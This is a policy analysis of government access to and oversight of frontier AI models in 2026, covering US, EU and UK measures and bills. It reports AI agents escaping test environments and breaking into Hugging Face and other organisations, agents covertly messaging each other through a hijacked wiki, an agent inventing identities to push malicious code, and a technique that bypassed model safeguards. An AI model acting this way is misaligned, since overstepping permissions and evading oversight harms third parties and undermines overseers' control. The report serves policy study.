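In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order gives the NSA's director authority over both the standard for a covered frontier model and the decision that a particular model meets it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake, such as a benchmark that misses an important kind of attack or a threshold set too high.

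The order does spread some of the responsibility, because three departments build the benchmark together and the director must consult other officials. But these departments and officials all belong to the same administration, and the director does not need their agreement, so Liu's criticism largely holds. Hiding the questions from developers prevents them from training a model on those questions, but this does not explain why no independent expert should see them.

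Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

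This would protect the assessment from developers' influence better than from the government's. The centres have long worked for the defence agencies, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor might hesitate to tell a major client that its benchmark was poor. Liu accepts that another stage would take time and money but considers this manageable. With a maximum of 30 days for each model, checking the benchmark in advance would probably be more useful than repeating every test.

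Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Hospital networks and banks could then check whether they qualified, and developers could tell whether officials had rejected a qualified partner for reasons outside the criteria.

### Whether a developer can afford to refuse

The published terms of the 2026 agreements and of the order include no penalty for developers that refuse. Critics argue that developers have to take part anyway, because the government is a large customer and can obstruct a release. TechTarget (2026) doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts.

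The government had already used its buying power against a developer. On 27 February 2026 the Defense Department announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to end their ties with the company within six months, according to RANE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to its own Pentagon deal hours later, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the timing did not look great. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, including in autonomous weapons, and not about testing, but any developer could see how much business it might lose by refusing the government.

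There is less evidence of a formal link between testing and government contracts. In March the US centre signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. The centre agreed to help develop ways of evaluating models on USAi, a platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI. NIST did not describe access before release as a condition of selling through the platform. The Pentagon testing plan that officials discussed in May would have come closer to such a link, but Trump's June order does not include it.

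The government also gains influence through trusted partners, a new model's first outside users, because developers that join the framework let officials help choose them. Without published criteria, officials could favour some businesses over others. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the public would be unlikely to find out if they did.

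#### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, against two Anthropic models released three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was for selected partners. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

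Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The directive to suspend access followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass those safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the administration's claim that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that weaker models could find the same flaws.

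The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at the US centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards that were in place when the Commerce Department imposed the controls. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

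OpenAI met less resistance because it agreed to delay its broad launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default". According to Conner, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

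The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that the order created an involuntary approval system. Conner, writing from the left, reaches much the same conclusion but allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Both are persuasive about releases, because officials halted one company's models and delayed another's within a month of an order that disclaimed preclearance.

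They are less persuasive about access for evaluators. Neither company had refused a test, and Anthropic's cooperation did not protect it. No public case shows what happens to a developer that withholds a model from the US centre. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also sent the export-control directive. A developer deciding whether to refuse the centre access has to consider what else the department could do, even if nobody makes a threat.

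This pressure can get evaluators more access without giving them a right to it. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. It did not describe these promises as a condition of getting its models back. The promises apply to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic named no one else to judge which models qualify. It specified no number of days and no penalty for an incomplete answer.

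Anthropic also asked for such rules to become law and to apply equally to all frontier developers. It had already said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

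## July to October 2026: AI agent break-ins and the first EU information requests

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither company had planned the attacks.

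The EU could enforce the AI Act from 2 August, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. Summer 2026 was therefore the first chance to compare how voluntary access and legal powers worked on the same events.

### Who told the governments

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Officials may well have first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, which could not tell them which developer to question.

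On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and the other company had each informed them privately before the incidents became public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The companies were still sending information, and the officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the events from a company's blog post. His complaint and the officials' account can both be right, because they concern different institutions. The AI Act requires a developer to report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to Parliament. Benifei and the public therefore probably did have to wait for the blog post.

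Other accounts support the officials, who had an interest in appearing well informed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which criticises OpenAI over a different incident, confirms that the company reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) also writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the hack to the European regulator. It is less clear how much notice the Commission had, because the officials' phrase, "before they become public", could mean several days or an hour.

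The timing is harder to establish for Britain and the United States. Neither country had a national law like the AI Act's reporting duty, and the published descriptions of their voluntary agreements cover testing and research but give no timetable for reporting an accident. UK AISI began its own tests on 25 July, when OpenAI's part was already public, so the date does not show whether OpenAI had told the institute privately.

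Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the request of American officials. But an arrangement triggered by a planned release would not have covered the second, unreleased model, and officials would not have learned from it whether OpenAI's test environment was secure.

### What UK AISI could measure

UK AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July. Models made 122 separate attempts at a task. In 10 of these runs, UK AISI recorded a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning steps the model had no permission to take.

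About 8% of the runs included at least one unsanctioned action, and those runs averaged nearly two each. These figures count a minor overstep the same as a break-in. With only 122 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, and different tasks or software could change it further. The tests are good evidence that models sometimes overstep their permissions, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

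The institute got this result without relying on a company's description of its own model, and the tests ended five days before the Commission could enforce a request for information. Government testers had seen unsanctioned behaviour ten times in four days, which would have been evidence against any developer's claim that such behaviour was a freak event.

But new runs could not show what had happened at Hugging Face or at the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. That would take the companies' records of the original tests. UK AISI could ask for those records, but it could not require either company to hand them over, list earlier incidents or disclose when its managers first knew.

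### Incidents that outsiders found

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents took effect before the Commission could enforce it. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

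That report concerned an incident from the spring. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Reuters had already established that the company's leaders knew weeks before they said anything.

It is unclear whether or when OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed in early September that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence because he spoke on the record for the body that received the report. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the incident on time, but the article does not explain the discrepancy. The date matters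 more than whether a report exists, because a report sent after researchers had exposed the incident would be hard to call prompt.

The evidence on another incident is clearer. On 11 September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

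If OpenAI is right, it may have had no serious incident to report. Euractiv points out that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly. The Next Web also found that none of the code's deadlines obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

Outsiders discovered both incidents, so neither legal route gave a government evaluator the first warning. Even a regulator with strong powers may not ask about an incident it does not know about, and a developer cannot report one that its own monitoring missed. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. These could help because an employee or customer may notice something that a company would prefer not to report. OpenAI disclosed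 further cases on 16 September and introduced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose law firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

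Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There were two groups of recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about:

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
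- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, and others that had not answered the Commission's informal questions before it used its legal power to request information.

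To answer the questions about outside evaluators fully, a developer might have to describe what UK AISI or a private tester had been able to examine before a launch under a voluntary arrangement. The British government had refused to comment on this in January. The AI Office could compare several developers' answers to see which gave testers versions with reduced safeguards and which offered little more than a customer's account.

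Virkkunen sent the safety questions to only some providers, because the Commission had already been in close contact with the others. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even though both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, because officials judged the documents insufficient.

At first Virkkunen would not name any recipients. By October she had named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the news service MLex had also listed Meta. One advantage of a law over an agreement is that it does not require a company's consent. The Commission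 could question Meta, which had not signed the EU's code of practice, and the Chinese companies, even though no Chinese developer has a known testing agreement with the US centre.

#### What "simple request for information" means

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The phrase has a settled meaning in other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for a false or misleading answer to either, or for not answering a formal decision, but not for failing to answer a simple request.

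The AI Act's articles do not divide requests this way. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, whatever its title. Euractiv, however, describes a two-step procedure. If a company does not reply, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company for failing to answer that one.

The title therefore probably means that the Commission planned to follow its usual practice of giving a company that doesn't reply another chance. Companies must still answer, since Euractiv and Inside IT both describe the requests as binding. A company that ignored the first letter would be relying more on the Commission's patience than on the wording of the Act. One that sent a misleading answer would have even less protection, because under the older laws the fine for misleading answers also applies to simple requests.

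#### Deadlines, answers and further questions

Each request had to include a deadline, but the Commission does not appear to have announced the deadlines. It has not published the questions or the answers either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the companies answered late, or whether any of the more than 30 companies asked about copyright failed to answer.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A November news report, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives a fuller list of questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company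 had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The October and November reports may describe the same letters. It is also unclear how those letters relate to the August requests, which already covered security. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said in a speech on 9 October that the Commission had used its first requests to ask whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission may have asked a general question in August and later asked about particular incidents.

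Asking how many incidents there have been is a sensible response to the wiki and RubyGems cases, because officials do not need to know about an incident before they ask. A developer that leaves an embarrassing case out of its answer risks a fine for an incomplete reply, even if it could have argued that the case was too minor to report under Article 55.

Both companies had replied by early December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission had not announced a fine, or an evaluation of either company's models.

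The AI Office may struggle to check what the companies told it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, an open letter from a group of non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The group urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power, test results and similar matters, and to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, complained that enforcement was falling short and that companies were not doing enough to keep control of their models.

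The United States also used compulsory powers, but through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, rather than the US centre. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These are formal orders that the FTC can ask a court to enforce. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, so the FTC may not ask the questions a technical evaluator would. It also has no published arrangement for passing the answers to the US centre.

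### Whether the AI Act reaches a developer's internal tests

The legal basis for the Commission's questions about the break-ins is disputed. The models attacked outsiders during tests, and the Act exempts testing and development before a model is on the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He argued that lawmakers had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Putting a product into service normally involves a decision by the company, and OpenAI did not decide to let its agent out.

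Küsters, of the think tank CEP, reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that the duty to report covers only providers of models already on the market, while the model in this case was unreleased and the test internal. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights.

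A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected some of its customers in the EU.

A regulator would want the power because an escaped agent can harm people just as much whether or not its developer has started selling it. But the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, and does not mention the effects of a test. A court could accept the Commission's interpretation by reading the exemption narrowly, in line with the Act's aim of preventing harm, but it would have to infer a good deal that the text does not say.

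The Commission has a stronger argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, which represents small European technology companies, points out that this model was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption for work before release would be little help to OpenAI for that model. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, as it has already said. The same argument would apply to Anthropic only if the Claude models involved were already on the EU market at the time of the tests.

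Bloomberg's sources described a third possibility, that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers risks from a model's development. The reading would also let the Commission examine whether the company took reasonable precautions, without having to show that the escaped agent had entered the market. The difficulty is connecting a duty that applies to a marketed model with a test of a different model.

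Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The strongest argument that it was reportable relies on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same break-in had involved only the unreleased model, the Commission would have had to rely on one of its two weaker arguments. OpenAI's decision to report does not prove that the law required it, because a company can report out of caution.

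The Commission can clearly ask how a provider secures and monitors a model that Europeans already use. A provider has better grounds to refuse questions about an internal test of an unreleased model, since the Commission can demand only information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, so no court has had to decide whether they could have refused. Either company could still raise the objection if the Commission opened proceedings or imposed a fine.

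Virkkunen has maintained that the existing Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. The Commission's scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use, according to Jahangir. Several members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, think the incidents exposed gaps in the law. The experts on the Act's scientific panel also told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Euronews.

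## Proposals for new legal powers in Britain and the United States, to December 2026

By August 2026 the EU AI Office could fine a developer that refused to answer its questions, while UK AISI and the US centre still depended on companies' consent. Politicians in Britain and the United States had already talked of changing the law, and that summer's break-ins by AI agents revived the argument. By early December neither Parliament nor Congress had passed any of the proposals, although three American states had passed laws of their own.

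### Britain's promise of a statutory footing

UK AISI is part of a government department, so ministers can rename it, change its remit or close it without a vote in Parliament. In 2024 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament would establish it. That November the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told senior lawmakers that companies might still submit their models voluntarily, according to *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* (Hersey, 2024).

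Vallance's remark was consistent with the promise, because an Act could establish the institute without compelling companies to give it access. Such an Act would govern the institute's relationship with ministers, and could fix its purpose, protect its director and budget, and give it a right to publish. Compelling access would require a law that governed the companies and defined which models it covered, what testers could ask for, when the developer had to answer and what happened if it refused.

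Parliament could create a right to publish without a power to compel access, or the reverse, and the two would solve different problems. In January 2026, ministers would not name the models the institute had tested. With a right to publish, the institute could have named them itself. Only a power to compel access would have helped when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release.

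Such a power might also make companies less willing to cooperate with the institute. In 2025 Anthropic gave it documents about weaknesses the company already knew of, and a company might write such documents more cautiously for a body that could fine it. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting a separate regulator impose the fines, but companies would still worry about what the institute passed on to the regulator.

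### The argument for staying voluntary

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the voluntary system more fully to Sandle of Reuters on 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins. He said the institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, which no country but the United States could match. He would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, but did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

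Narayan's argument is good if the access is as wide as he described, because a law takes years to write and might obtain little that the institute does not already get. But "almost every" allows for exceptions, and the government has not identified them. His July evidence was also narrower, mentioning recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is a known exception even among those three companies.

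The government has economic reasons for caution too. Sandle notes that the government sees AI as a driver of growth, that Britain attracts more AI investment than any other European country, and that its light regulation is closer to America's than to the EU's. A developer that objected to a compulsory test could launch in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all.

An access law would also have to define what counts as the model. eWeek asks whether a compulsory test would cover the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. In the institute's July tests, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. It could attempt this only because the testers had given it internet access. If the law gave the institute only the model and a prompt box, a company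 could comply in full and the testers might never see such behaviour.

In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham set out those principles in a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

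Leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, so an international agreement could achieve more than a British law if the United States and China joined it. But an agreement between governments would not by itself oblige a company to let UK AISI test anything, so Britain would still need an access law to enforce the "independent checks" against an unwilling developer. The government has not given a date for such a law.

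### The White House accord and its auditors

President Trump chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
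2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

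Unlike the US centre's testing agreements, the accord's controls apply during training as well as around a release, so they could catch an agent that escapes from an internal test. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, though NIST had not announced testing agreements with either company by May. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

The proposal gives government evaluators no new power to demand information. The company hires the auditor, who reports to its board. An official at the US centre who wanted to read the audit would still have to ask for it.

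The signatories gave no dates until early December, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and should aim to convene the board committee by the same date.

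A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. According to the Associated Press, the administration had still not explained in November how it would monitor compliance with the accord. Journalists can check whether companies meet the published dates, but the announcement includes no commitment to publish the audits.

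Governments that have legal powers could still use the audits. The company would have the auditor's report, so the EU AI Office could ask for it if it needed the report to assess compliance with the AI Act. A frank report might therefore later give a regulator evidence, and a company worried about this has a reason to keep the auditor's instructions narrow.

### The US centre's reporting line

While the companies prepared to hire auditors, the government's own testers were becoming somewhat less independent of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six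 months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre.

On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts rely on unnamed officials and differ on how formal the change was, but they agree on its direction.

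The centre was poorly placed to resist. It had hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. OpenAI was among those asking for more money and support for the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, since an evaluator close to the president might get a dangerous finding acted on quickly but might also learn which findings were unwelcome.

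There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to notice if someone had, because the centre no longer publishes and no statute specifies whom it answers to. Kratsios also attended the December meeting at which the companies agreed their audit dates. If the reported plan went ahead, senior testers would report to an official who also negotiates with the companies they test.

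A statute could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its methods and record any instruction to withhold a finding. This would make interference harder to hide, though it could not make the centre wholly independent of the president. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a House draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would establish the centre in law and have it lead work on standards. The draft would also require developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new model at or before its release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

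This resembles the establishing Act that Britain promised in 2024. It would make the centre more permanent, and the published reports would give testers more information, but these provisions would not let the centre demand access to a model.

### What the federal bills would let an evaluator demand

In 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require government testing of AI models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The 2026 proposals in Congress differ mainly in whether officials would examine a model themselves or rely on private auditors.

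#### Warner's bill: weights to the NSA

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose stated purpose is to improve how the country tracks security and safety incidents involving AI. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, developers would also have to register it and give the NSA its weights and details of how it runs, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

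No voluntary agreement is publicly known to provide this much. With the weights, NSA staff could test a model without relying on the company's server, but they would still need a way to confirm that the company later sold the same version. Twenty-one days is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

A developer that did not comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or $36.5 million over a year. A company with billions in revenue might accept that if handing over the weights meant falling behind a competitor. But the fine could be set higher, and because it grows daily, it penalizes delay directly, while the EU's fines for model providers do so only indirectly.

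Under the bill, the NSA could not stop a release. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the bill does not require companies to get government approval or fix any problems the testers find. The NSA's director would "share relevant guidance" and the company would decide what to do with it. If testers found on the fifth day that a model could break into power stations, the bill would not prevent the company from releasing it on the twenty-second.

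King & Spalding also notes that the bill defines frontier models by what they can do rather than by the computing power used to train them. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. But a developer would have to judge its own model's abilities to know whether it was covered, and a company that tested its model inadequately might conclude in good faith that the law did not apply.

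If the NSA held every leading developer's weights, a spy who got into its store could steal several companies' most valuable models at once. The government could reduce this risk by testing on the companies' premises, but it would then lose some of the control over the test that makes the bill attractive.

Warner and four Democratic colleagues raised other complaints about the existing voluntary system in August, when they asked the administration about its opaque standards for judging a model's security risk and the unanswered questions about Executive Order 14409 (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September he joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in proposing a separate bill for an AI Safety Board. Schatz argues that Congress should set safety rules now, before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, *Schatz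 Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act: private auditors and emergency orders

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It relies on independent verifiers and sets developers' duties according to their size. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. One that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The Act has a third category for even larger developers.

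The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

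These orders could apply to a model that a company never intended to sell, which the EU AI Act may not cover. But officials would need evidence to justify an order, and much of it would probably come from the company's incident reports and its auditor. The auditors' independence from the industry would therefore matter a great deal, and the proposed US Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report on it each year.

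The definitions could also cause disputes. The U.S. House bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. A tester who got a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus would have to consider whether a similar explanation was already public. The exclusion is sensible for a single fact, but harder to apply when a model gathers many public facts and corrects the user's mistakes.

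#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed its own law. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and the company confirmed it was genuine. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft's rules on testing. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

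Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department. The period starts when they complete their assessment, so it would not stop a company from slowing the assessment down. The duty also would not cover a risk that was worrying but not yet imminent, such as a model that could nearly escape its developer's control, so officials would have less warning of dangers that were still developing.

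Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that officials would have to prove this to a court and that the evaluators would not need a licence.

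Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is fair, since that Act would let the Commerce secretary act on a preliminary finding, but the claim about current law is less certain. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models without needing a court's approval. The draft would make stopping a model harder only if it replaced such powers, or if judges treated its stricter test as the one Congress now wanted.

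After the June restrictions, Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a court's approval. But if the government's own testers thought as highly of the safeguards as Anthropic reported, the episode also supports judicial review. A law could allow a short emergency order, followed soon by a court hearing. Anthropic defended its draft as "sensible policies", but admitted that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and said it would rewrite it.

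#### Why Congress has not acted

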